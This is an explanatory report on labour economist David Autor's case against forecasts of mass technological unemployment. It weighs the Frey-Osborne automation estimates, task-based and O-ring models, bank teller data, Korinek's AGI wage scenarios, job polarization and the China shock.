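# David Autor's case against predictions of the end of work

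## What did the forecasts claim, and how did Autor answer the 47 percent figure?

David Autor is a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how technology and trade affect employment and pay. For more than a decade he has argued against forecasts of technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing labour faster than new uses for it appear. He argues that automation changes which jobs exist and what they pay, but does not eliminate the demand for workers.

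In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne (2013) classed 47 percent of US employment as at high risk of computerization. This is the best-known number on the other side of the debate from Autor. By August 2019 their study had more than 4,100 citations, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), and other researchers had applied its estimates to dozens of countries.

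### The automation scare of the 1960s

People worried about machines taking their jobs long before the technology that revived the fear. Autor (2015) begins *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* with the Luddites and then reprints part of "The Automation Jobless", a TIME magazine story of February 24, 1961. TIME's writers observed that new industries had once hired far more people than they put out of business, but that many of the newer ones did not, and that automation had begun to take office jobs as well as factory jobs.

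President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on the question in 1964, when productivity was rising so fast that some people feared it would outstrip the demand for labour. The commissioners reported in 1966 that the general level of demand for goods and services affected how many people were out of work, and for how long, far more than technology did. "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work," they wrote. They still recommended a guaranteed minimum income for each family, government jobs for the hard-core unemployed and two years of free further education, according to a newspaper report that Autor cites.

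Autor concedes that we can't be sure from this history what a new kind of machine will do. He writes that no economic law guarantees every adult a living based only on "sound mind and good character." His case therefore depends on his account of what work computers can and cannot do.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published that account in 2003. They treated a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may be able to do. A bookkeeper, for example, adds up columns, chases missing receipts and explains the result to the owner. Software took over the addition long ago, leaving the bookkeeper with the other two tasks.

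They sorted tasks into three groups. A task is routine if a programmer can fully write down its steps as rules, even if it is not dull or easy. Examples include bookkeeping calculations, sorting and retrieving records, and repeated motions on an assembly line. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, intuition, creativity and persuasion, and they make up much of the work of managers and professionals. Manual tasks, such as cooking, cleaning and home care, require people to adapt to their surroundings and deal with others in person. Computers displaced workers mainly from routine tasks. Abstract and manual tasks were harder to automate because people cannot state the rules they follow when doing them, a difficulty Autor calls Polanyi's paradox.

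Frey and Osborne built on this scheme but argued that machine learning, in which a computer infers rules from data, had already extended automation well beyond routine tasks. One of their best examples came from the 2003 paper, where Autor and his co-authors had named driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as non-routine tasks. Engineers were automating both ten years later.

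### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks and rates occupations on standard scales. After matching it to official employment figures for 2010, they had 702 occupations, which accounted for about 97 percent of US jobs.

From these they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled each one by hand as automatable or not. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. The 37 they marked automatable included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants, and the other 33 included surgeons, clergy, lawyers and plumbers.

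To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations they needed traits that O*NET measures for every job. They named three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work at which machines still did badly, and chose nine O*NET variables to represent them:

| Bottleneck | O*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
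| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier to predict the 70 labels from the nine variables. For each occupation it estimated a hidden score *f* and converted the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−f), so that a score of zero means even odds. The method, a Gaussian process, allows the relationship between the variables and the score to be curved rather than a straight line. To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, it averaged 0.894. This good result shows that the classifier could reproduce the researchers' opinions, but it isn't evidence that those opinions were right.

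Finally, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability exceeded 0.7 and low risk if it fell below 0.3. By those cut-offs, 47 percent of the 2010 workforce was in high-risk occupations, 19 percent in medium-risk ones and 33 percent in low-risk ones. The high-risk group included most transport, logistics and office support workers, and many people in sales and services. They wrote that machines could take over these occupations within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

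The 47 percent figure measures technical susceptibility, meaning the share of 2010 jobs in occupations that, according to their model, machines could probably take over entirely. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages and equipment prices, which determine whether a machine is worth buying, as well as regulation and public resistance. They also left out jobs that new technology might create, so the figure cannot be a forecast of unemployment. But they also wrote that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which readers could understandably take as a forecast.

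### Autor's direct replies

In his 2015 paper, Autor asks whether machines will soon be able to do the vast majority of tasks. He discusses Frey and Osborne in footnote 8, where he points to their "widely cited (albeit unpublished)" article for the view that "just about anything can now be computerized". He quotes them at some length, ending with their claim that, bottlenecks aside, it is "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task" given sufficient data. He replies in the main text that his "reading of the evidence suggests otherwise."

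The 47 percent figure does not appear in Autor's paper. He disputes the premise about what machines can do, but not the number or the labels and cut-off behind it. His interpretation is a little unfair, since Frey and Osborne acknowledge in the passage he quotes that bottlenecks persist, and they put a third of employment at low risk because of them. Autor's description of the study as "unpublished" was accurate until September 2016, when it appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

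Autor was blunter in a 2017 interview with Undark, *Five Questions for David Autor*. When asked about the 47 percent figure, he answered, "The predictions are rather sensationalist." He said it made little sense to ask whether automation would affect jobs, because it would affect 100 percent of them. His example was medical testing, which was becoming more automated and giving doctors more data to interpret. He added that there was no fixed amount of work to do, that the net number of jobs was rising, and that the effects of automation were harder to predict than anyone understood.

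A commenter on the interview called the remark about a fixed amount of work a red herring, since unemployment can rise even if the amount of work is not fixed. The objection is fair, because rejecting the idea of a fixed amount of work removes one argument for mass joblessness but does not show that new demand for workers will arrive in time. Autor relies on separate arguments about complementarity and demand to make that case.

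He returned to the subject as co-chair of MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future, whose report came out in late 2020. When he presented it in January 2021, in a webinar transcribed as GovAI's *David Autor, Katya Klinova & Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*, he did not mention Frey and Osborne but addressed forecasts like theirs. He said headlines often predict that a laboratory invention will lead to the mass displacement of labour, but he knew of no examples where that had happened. His main example was the self-driving vehicle. He cited estimates that such vehicles would eventually displace between 1.3 and 2.3 million transport workers, but said that lorries stay in service for decades and that the roads and warehouses around them have to change too. He added that airliners, which had three pilots fifty years earlier, still had two.

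This argument is about pace, which Frey and Osborne had expressly declined to estimate, so it works better against the popular reading of their figure than against the figure itself. Autor has since criticized such studies on different grounds, arguing in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) that a focus on exposure alone misses how differently automation can affect experts and non-experts.

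### Why other researchers got 9 and 14 percent

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn disputed the 47 percent figure on the grounds that people with the same job title do not all do the same tasks. They used PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which workers report what they do, and estimated how those reports related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They then calculated a risk for each worker. On this method, only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. The OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the survey, published a similar analysis in 2018 and estimated 14 percent across its members.

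There are good reasons to doubt the usual explanation for the gap between the 47 percent and 9 percent estimates, which is that most jobs look safer when one examines tasks instead of whole occupations. Osborne and Frey (2018), defending their own 47 percent estimate in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that the work of a cashier or a taxi driver hardly varies between employers. They also objected that the 9 percent study included workers' sex, education and income among its inputs, so it rated a taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than one without. Coelli and Borland, who are critical of the 47 percent estimate, also doubt the usual explanation. They attribute the difference mainly to the survey data, which sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and so blur the contrasts between occupations.

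The estimates also depend on the cut-off for high risk, which is a 70 percent probability of automation. In the OECD's results, the median job had a probability of 48 percent, and 32 percent of jobs were between 50 and 70 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 50 percent would raise the OECD's estimate from 14 to 46 percent of jobs. Frey and Osborne's classifier gives most occupations a probability near zero or one, so far more of them exceed 70 percent. All three estimates rely on the same 70 occupations labelled by hand.

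### The labels and the record

Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne who thank Autor for his comments, concentrate their criticism on those labels. Their leading example is accountants and auditors. Frey and Osborne labeled the occupation fully automatable, yet its O*NET task list includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to operations. The instruction to assume that data was available was also a problem, because gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

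Coelli and Borland also found that the occupations with the highest predicted risk tended to require more manual dexterity, the reverse of what one would expect if dexterity were a bottleneck. The 47 percent figure also depends on the cut-off for high risk. The share rises to 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and falls to 31 percent with 0.9. The first of these criticisms seems the most damaging, because better statistics cannot correct a bad label.

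In 2018 Osborne and Frey defended their study by saying it "wasn't even a prediction". It described what technology could do, without estimating when. They also defended their classifier, which had rated waiters as automatable when the experts had not. They took the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the classifier was right, though one chain is weak evidence about an occupation. Two years later Frey told the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", but he repeated in the same interview that jobs at risk won't necessarily disappear.

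If the 47 percent figure was a prediction, it has done poorly so far. Coelli and Borland found that US employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent from 2013 to 2018, against 10.9 percent in the rest. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Higher-risk occupations did grow more slowly overall, but the link almost disappeared once Coelli and Borland sorted occupations as routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual, as Autor's 2003 framework does. That framework had the better record over those years, since routine cognitive work, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent while the other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent.

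Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) take a longer view in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper that covers 2019 to 2024. They found that employment was weaker in the high- and medium-risk occupations than in the low-risk ones, and that wages rose in all three groups. The ranking is therefore somewhat informative, but the period includes the pandemic, so automation may not be the whole cause of the difference.

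Frey and Osborne have revised their view. In 2013 they rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects as being at low risk of automation. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation. They now expected many jobs without in-person contact to disappear, such as those of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators. They thought people would keep work that depends on lasting personal relationships, real originality or unstructured physical settings, unless there were major leaps in the technology. They also suspected that language models were close to the limit of what they could do. That guess now looks wrong, because Broady and colleagues describe progress since then on all three of the original bottlenecks.

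In the same essay, Frey and Osborne object to counting tasks. They point out that nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts, yet the lamplighters are gone. A task-by-task analysis would have called their job safe. Autor does not deny that whole occupations can disappear in this way. Both sides cite the fall in agriculture's share of the US workforce, from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Osborne and Frey use it to argue that 47 percent is not an extreme figure, while Autor uses it to ask why there is still so much work.

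## Why did Autor expect demand for workers to survive automation?

Autor starts his 2015 paper from the fact that firms buy most workplace machines to save labour, and the machines usually do. This makes it surprising that technology hasn't already put most people out of work. His explanation depends on which tasks machines leave to people, how customers respond to lower prices, where they spend the money they save, and how easily workers can move into the jobs that benefit.

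### The O-ring argument

When a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, the tasks left to the worker often become more valuable. Economists call this complementarity, and Autor thinks that journalists and even experts tend to overlook it. He explains it with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. In this model, production is a chain of steps, and a single failure ruins the product. The model is named after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

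In a simple version, step *i* succeeds with probability qᵢ, and the whole product works with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. The benefit of making one step more reliable therefore depends on how likely all the other steps are to succeed together. Suppose a product takes ten steps, a person does the last one, and the other nine each succeed 90 percent of the time. All nine succeed together only 39 percent of the time, so if the worker becomes ten percentage points more reliable, the product's chance of working rises by 3.9 points. Once machines raise the other nine steps to 99 percent, the same improvement by the worker adds 9.1 points.

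Autor applies the same reasoning to machines that make steps cheaper or faster. The reasoning holds only if every step is essential and machines can't do the last one. It concerns the value of human work, not the number of people doing it, so a firm could respond to better machines by paying one excellent worker more and dismissing the rest. Whether the firm needs more workers or fewer depends on how much more it can sell.

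### Lower prices and new spending

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose, in an example that is not Autor's own, that an industry with 100 workers raises output per worker by 25 percent and cuts its price by 20 percent, to 1/1.25 of the old price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, customers buy 1.25^ε times as much. Each worker now makes 1.25 times as much, so the industry needs 1.25^(ε−1) times as many workers.

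| Elasticity (ε) | Units sold (100 before) | Workers needed (100 before) | Customers' spending (100 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 112 | 112 |

The same machine eliminates about 11 percent of the industry's jobs in the first case and adds about 12 percent in the last. The example assumes that labour is the only cost, that wages stay the same, and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. Autor's real examples are food and health care. Households spent a shrinking share of their income on food as farming became vastly more productive, but the share they spent on health grew as medical technology improved.

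The spending column shows that at an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 11 less on this industry than before. Under these assumptions, that is what it cost to employ the 11 workers the industry no longer needs. If customers spend that money on other things that people make, other employers will need about 11 more workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, the industry hires 12 people, but its customers have to take the extra money they spend on it from somewhere else. The elasticity in one industry therefore mainly determines where people work. Total demand for workers depends on whether people keep spending their income and whether producing what they buy still takes human labour.

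Autor gives historical examples of this shift in spending. In the 1920s, cars displaced the trades that served horse travel, and then roadside motels and fast food restaurants opened to serve motorists. As people became richer, they also bought more restaurant meals, haircuts and cleaning, which technology had changed little. He adds the condition that the elasticity of substitution between the advancing and lagging sectors must be no greater than one. This means people must not be too willing to give up services like haircuts for more of whatever machines have made cheap.

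He also doubts that people are close to having everything they want. He calculated that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few chose to. People did take some of the gains as shorter hours, longer holidays and earlier retirement, but they spend much of their free time shopping, travelling and eating out. In a talk transcribed on Amara (2016), Autor called this principle "human insatiability, or greed, if you like", and pointed out that a larger fraction of US adults had jobs in 2016 than in 1890.

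Labour supply, the last part of the argument, affects pay more than it affects the number of jobs. If many people can do the work that automation has made more valuable, they will move into it and hold wages down. In Autor's extreme case, so many people became estate agents when house prices rose that average earnings in the business did not rise at all. Professional training takes at least five to ten years, so higher demand raises professionals' pay for a long time before new entrants arrive. Almost anyone can enter cleaning or care work, so Autor expected modest wage gains there.

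### Bank tellers before and after 2010

The number of US bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though the number of cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010 to about 400,000. Autor uses this case, which the economist James Bessen had documented, because it contradicts the assumption that cash machines reduced the number of tellers. President Obama cited the machines in a 2011 interview as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers. The economist Timothy Taylor, who quotes him in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), would also have guessed that they had reduced the number of tellers.

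Bessen's explanation combines two parts of Autor's argument. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. From 1988 to 2004, the average branch lost more than a third of its tellers, while banks increased their city branches by more than 40 percent. The remaining tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments, which banks called relationship banking.

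The bank teller example is weaker than its fame suggests. If each branch loses a third of its tellers, the number of branches must rise by half to keep total teller employment steady. A rise of a little over 40 percent leaves employment about 7 percent lower. The growth in teller jobs from 1980 to 2010 must therefore have come partly from other years or from branches outside the cities. Autor notes that tellers became a smaller share of all workers even as their number rose. He also notes that bank deregulation encouraged the new branches. Lawmakers relaxed the rules on branching in the 1980s and 1990s, so cash machines were not the only cause of the growth in branches.

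Autor warned readers not to treat the bank teller example "as paradigmatic", because technological change doesn't always raise employment or leave everyone better off. He wrote that a teller who could count money but not sell services was unlikely to do well at a modern bank.

His warning was timely, since teller employment seems to have begun falling before he wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* found 607,960 tellers. The 2012 edition of the bureau's occupational profile, *Tellers*, put the number at 560,000 in 2010 and projected 567,300 for 2020, but in May 2020 the bureau found only 423,570. By 2025 the figure was 339,200, about 39 percent below the 2010 level, and the bureau now projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035.

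The bureau's economists attribute the decline to online banking and mobile cheque deposits, which give customers less reason to visit a branch. They also expect better cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in the remaining branches. The first cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, whereas phones removed much of the need for branches. Autor expects individual occupations to shrink, so the fall in teller numbers doesn't contradict his claim about total employment. But he can no longer use tellers as his best-known example of an occupation that grew alongside automation.

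### Evidence from whole economies

Testing a claim about total employment requires looking across many industries. Autor and the Dutch economist Anna Salomons tried to do this in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018), using four decades of comparable industry data from rich countries. Because they could not observe automation directly, they used growth in total factor productivity, which is output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. They looked for growth that the same industry shared across countries, to help separate technology from local events such as a national recession. They then traced what happened to employment in the industry itself, in its customer and supplier industries, and in the whole economy as incomes rose.

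Industries with faster productivity growth lost jobs, but gains elsewhere outweighed those losses as customer industries expanded and people spent their higher incomes. This roughly matches the worked example, although total factor productivity also includes the effects of better management and other improvements besides automation.

Labour's share of income, the part of an industry's value added that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, did not recover in the same way. It fell in the industries where productivity grew fastest, and Autor and Salomons found no offsetting rise elsewhere. Employment can grow while labour's share shrinks if output grows faster than total pay. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2019) also concluded from the previous four decades of US history that rising productivity does not guarantee gains for the typical worker. The 2018 study therefore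 supports Autor on the number of jobs but weakens any assumption that workers will receive a steady share of what machines produce.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), which covers the United States from 1940 to 2018, Autor, Caroline Chin, Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller examined what new jobs consist of, which neither the teller case nor the productivity data shows. Their main source was an index the Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms. They compared successive editions to see when a title first appeared. Later additions include fingernail technicians and solar photovoltaic electricians. They estimated that about six in ten workers in 2018 were in job specialties that had not existed in 1940.

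That number alone can't show that technology created more work than it destroyed, since people may have moved from old specialties to new ones. The four economists therefore compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation for an occupation if it resembled the tasks its workers performed, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. The same occupations often received both kinds of patent. More augmentation was associated with more new job titles and higher demand for workers. Automation was associated with lower demand, and it slowed the appearance of new titles.

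Automation reduced the demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than in the four decades before, and the positive effect of augmentation did not grow to match. New work kept appearing, as Autor's argument requires, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that it will automatically make up for all the work lost. The specialties that appeared after 1980 were also concentrated in highly paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, so a displaced clerk or machine operator could not count on moving into one.

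### The lump-of-labour dispute

Economists often answer fears about automation by calling them an example of the "lump of labor" fallacy. In a 2014 paper for a central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole, Autor defined this fallacy as supposing that higher productivity must reduce employment "because there is only a finite amount of work to do." He wrote that economists had historically rejected the Luddites' concerns on these grounds.

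Tom Walker, who writes for the blog EconoSpeak, had already objected to the argument a year earlier. He complained mainly that it attributes to workers a belief they may never have held and so leaves their actual concerns unaddressed. According to EconoSpeak's *Nuance Eludes the Technology and Employment Story* (2013), Autor replied that his aim was a "more nuanced interpretation of the legitimate concerns" about technology and jobs, and apparently told Walker that he had missed the point. Walker answered that he shared the aim and that talk of a fallacy hindered it. He compared Autor's outlook to that of the economists Keynes mocked for promising only that the sea will be flat after the storm. He also proposed treating labour as a common resource that workers have reason to protect together, rather than as a commodity each person sells alone.

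Walker went further in a second EconoSpeak post, after the Jackson Hole paper, writing that the amount of labour people can perform in a given period is finite and that only some of it can be paid employment. He called the fallacy charge an "alibi", meaning an excuse for the market system that leaves out what happened to the workers. He also criticised Autor for saying that the long-run effects "should in theory be positive", because a theory of where the economy settles doesn't describe how it gets there.

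Walker's point that work is finite barely weakens Autor's argument, which requires only that the amount of paid work, though finite at any moment, can grow when prices fall and incomes rise. The objection about timing is stronger. In the worked example, customers immediately spent their savings and other employers immediately hired the 11 displaced workers. Real workers may wait years for new jobs and may lack the skills the new employers want. Autor would probably accept much of this, since his 2015 paper gives reasons why particular workers lose out. His argument does not need the claim that the Luddites made an arithmetic mistake, and is stronger without it.

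### Korinek's objection: machines that can do every task

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, accepts complementarity but argues that it may not last. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2025), he gives his own version of the O-ring story. If production takes 100 steps and machines can do 99 of them, the last step limits output, and the people who do it are valuable because they are scarce. If a machine can do that step too, competition pushes the worker's wage down towards the cost of the machine, and no human task remains for automation to make more valuable. Spending the savings elsewhere doesn't help workers either if machines can also make whatever people buy next.

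Korinek and Suh (2024) turned this into a formal model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, work is divided into small tasks of differing complexity. Machines take over increasingly complex tasks while the economy accumulates capital, which makes the remaining human work more productive. If there is always enough work too complex for machines, wages can rise indefinitely. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may also fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

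A simulation Korinek showed in the lecture illustrates the problem for Autor's evidence. Wages rose until machines did about 80 percent of tasks, then plummeted. That threshold depends on the numbers he put into the model, so it is not a forecast. But if the economy works anything like this, we would expect two centuries of rising wages whether or not a collapse lay ahead.

Korinek also thinks that counting jobs can mislead. Most adults need to work, so when demand for labour falls they tend to accept lower pay. After a period of disruption, the number of jobs may be close to what it was, but many people might not earn enough to live on.

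Autor and Korinek debated the question in a New York Times round table in February 2026. As Wladawsky-Berger summarises it, Korinek argued that the leading AI companies would not be making hundred-billion-dollar bets if they expected only minor effects on the labour market. Autor replied that those companies could succeed without ending work for most people, because their breakthroughs might create value in health care, education, construction and other fields. He said that Silicon Valley had never employed many people, yet its rise coincided with strong job growth. He added that cars, aircraft and telecommunications were once new industries, and all employ people.

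Korinek conceded that the companies' bets might fail, but said that past economic relationships were no more certain to hold. New technologies had led to rising employment and wages, he said, "but we cannot be sure that this will be true in the future."

Autor's examples don't really answer this. Car makers and airlines hired people because no machine could do the work, and Korinek is asking what happens when one can. A better reply is that machines won't become that capable, or that people will keep wanting some things from other people. Autor said something close to this in June 2026, in a Wall Street Journal discussion excerpted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. He did not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value." He may be right, but this is a judgement about future machines and customers, and he can't derive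 it from the O-ring model, which assumes that a human step remains.

Korinek says that no economic law makes new technologies create jobs, and Autor similarly wrote in 2015 that no economic law guarantees everyone a living. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) includes the complete obsolescence of human labour among the scenarios for which people might prepare. Autor had also discussed models in 2015 in which a burst of robot productivity enriches the robots' owners and reduces demand for the next generation's work. He concluded that the fundamental threat in those models was misgovernance, not the technology, because an appropriate tax on capital could spread the gains.

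## If work does not run out, who loses?

Autor argues that automation can harm workers even when total employment does not fall, because many people can lose good jobs and find worse ones. He first documented this in the occupations that computers changed after 1980.

### The shrinking middle

Job polarization occurs when high-paid and low-paid occupations gain share of employment while those in the middle lose it. In his 2015 paper, Autor tracked four groups of middle-skill occupations: sales, office and administrative work, production work, and machine operation and labouring. They made up 60 percent of US employment outside farming in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Middle-wage occupations also lost employment share in all 16 European countries for which he gives figures.

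The routine tasks that computers took over were concentrated in middle-paid jobs, while abstract tasks are mostly well paid and manual tasks mostly poorly paid. Firms therefore needed fewer people in middle-paid jobs, and employment grew in high-paid and low-paid ones.

Growing demand for cleaners and carers raised their pay in the 1990s, when employers were very short of workers. After 2000 these occupations grew even faster, but their wages fell. Computers do little to make a cleaner or a security guard more productive, and newcomers can enter the work easily, which keeps pay from rising far. Autor had a "strong hunch" that many of the newcomers had lost middle-skill jobs or could no longer find them. If so, the losses spread from office and factory workers to people whose own work computers had not changed.

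In the best-paid jobs, too few new workers arrived to hold pay down. Among American men with less than ten years' work experience, the college-educated worked about 40 percent of the hours in 1975 and almost the same share in 2005, even though the rewards for a degree had risen greatly.

### Did automation cause the inequality?

Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, agree with Autor that automation has not caused lasting joblessness, but they deny that it explains unequal pay. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), they pointed out that most wage inequality is between people in the same occupation, so the movement of jobs between occupations can't explain it. They also argued that polarization had stopped by the 2000s, when employment grew mainly in the lowest-paid occupations, but that the gap between top and middle earners kept widening.

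Their other objection is that inequality increased during a period of slower automation. Output per hour, which they use as one indicator of automation, grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, when pay rose at roughly the same rate for everyone, but by only 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, when inequality increased. They blame the increase on policy, including weaker unions, lower labour standards, the handling of globalization and a failure to maintain full employment.

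Autor had answered an earlier version of this argument, which Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt published in 2013. In a footnote he called it "for the most part extremely careful", but he disputed their claim that low-wage service jobs began to grow only in the 2000s, which conflicted with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. He considered the evidence for employment polarization unambiguous, but conceded that the real issue was how far it explained unequal wages. He thought it foolish to attribute the changes in the labour market to any single cause.

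A better reply to the objection about timing comes from *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, in which the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025) updates work he did with Autor and Claudia Goldin on the pay gap between workers with and without degrees. That gap depends on whether the supply of educated workers keeps up with employers' demand for them. Supply grew quickly from 1940 to 1980 and more slowly afterwards, so technology could have raised demand steadily throughout and widened the gap only after 1980. This does not explain why people in the same occupation earn such different amounts, and Katz also gives unions and minimum wages a role.

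US wage inequality has narrowed modestly since about 2015. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor credited state minimum-wage laws for much of the improvement before the pandemic and a shortage of workers for the improvement after it. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute had been giving similar explanations. Polarization is good evidence of which jobs machines removed, but it explains only part of the inequality in pay.

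### The prediction that polarization would end

Autor predicted in 2015 that employment polarization would not continue indefinitely. Radiology technicians, electricians and many modern office workers combine routine technical tasks with judgment and personal contact. He conjectured that employers could not give the technical tasks to a machine and the rest to a low-skilled worker without a large drop in quality.

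Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that polarization slowed after 2010 and stopped after 2016. But middle-skilled jobs kept losing ground. Between 2016 and 2022, the employment shares of low-skilled and middle-skilled jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points, and the share of high-skilled jobs rose by slightly more than 4. Autor was right that the pattern would end, but it ended because low-paid service jobs stopped growing, which Deming and his co-authors attribute mainly to rising pay at the bottom and a shortage of workers. Autor's more specific forecast, that a "significant stratum" of middle-skill jobs would persist, is too vague for these figures to contradict.

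Deming and colleagues also measured how much employment moved between broad occupational groups in each decade. The period from 1990 to 2017 had the least movement since 1880, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers disrupted the labour market. One answer is that the kind of change mattered as well as the speed. Between 1940 and 1980, as farm and labouring jobs disappeared, office jobs multiplied and skilled manual work held steady. After 1980, office jobs and skilled manual work both declined, and a growing share of people without degrees worked in low-paid services.

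### Easy tasks and expert tasks

In 2025 Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson argued that automating part of someone's job can leave that person better or worse off, depending on which part is automated. They focus on expertise, meaning scarce know-how that a task requires and that the market pays for. Pay depends more on scarcity than on social value. A crossing guard protects children's lives, but most adults could learn the work quickly, so it pays little.

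Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that half of a job is expert work worth $45 an hour and half is simple work worth $15, so the job pays about $30. If a machine takes over the simple half, the remaining work is worth closer to $45, but only experts can do it. If the machine takes over the expert half instead, the remaining work is worth closer to $15, and almost anyone can do it. Pay and employment therefore tend to move in opposite directions.

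| What the machine takes | Example | Who can do the remaining work | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easy part | Bookkeeping, in accounting | Fewer people | Rises | Falls |
| The expert part | Knowing the routes, in taxi driving | More people | Falls | Rises |

Autor gave the examples of taxi drivers and accountants in the interview with Mounk. Taxi drivers used to need detailed knowledge of their city, but a driver with a phone and a ride-hailing app can start work in a city he has never visited. Many more people could then do the job, which was good for them and bad for the drivers who had spent years learning the streets. In accounting, software took over the bookkeeping, and accountants moved on to planning and forecasting.

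The account is clearer about pay than about employment, because demand can outweigh the effect in the table. If cheap software leads firms to buy far more financial planning, the number of accountants may rise even though the job has become harder to enter. The account still explains why Autor objects to measuring exposure alone, because a list of exposed occupations can group taxi drivers with accountants even though automation lowers the value of expertise in taxi driving and raises it in accounting.

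### A million jobs destroyed, a million created

In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, an interview for Issues in Science and Technology, Autor asked listeners to imagine that a million jobs disappear and a million new ones replace them. The people who take the new jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old ones. He added that a labour market that is 5 percent better on average might be 90 percent worse for some people and 95 percent better for others. With those figures, if everyone started with the same income, about 51 people in a hundred would gain and 49 would lose.

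Data science is one of Autor's examples of new work. The Census Bureau did not recognise the occupation in 1980, and the United States now has about a quarter of a million data scientists. A translator who loses her living to software is unlikely to become one, though her children might. Retraining takes years, and she may have a family to support in the meantime. Autor says that changes of occupation this large usually happen between generations, and that most displaced workers do find jobs, but at lower pay, because their skills are no longer in demand.

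### Lessons from the China shock

Autor's views on displacement owe much to his research with David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. US manufacturers cut about 4 million jobs in seven years, and he attributes an important part of that to Chinese competition. The losses were small in an economy with more than 150 million workers, but they were concentrated in places that made textiles, clothing and furniture, many of them in the South. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* that wages stayed depressed and unemployment high in the most exposed areas for at least a decade.

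The Economic Policy Institute calculated that between 1999 and 2007, Chinese imports reduced the employment rate about four times as much each year as industrial robots did. It used estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

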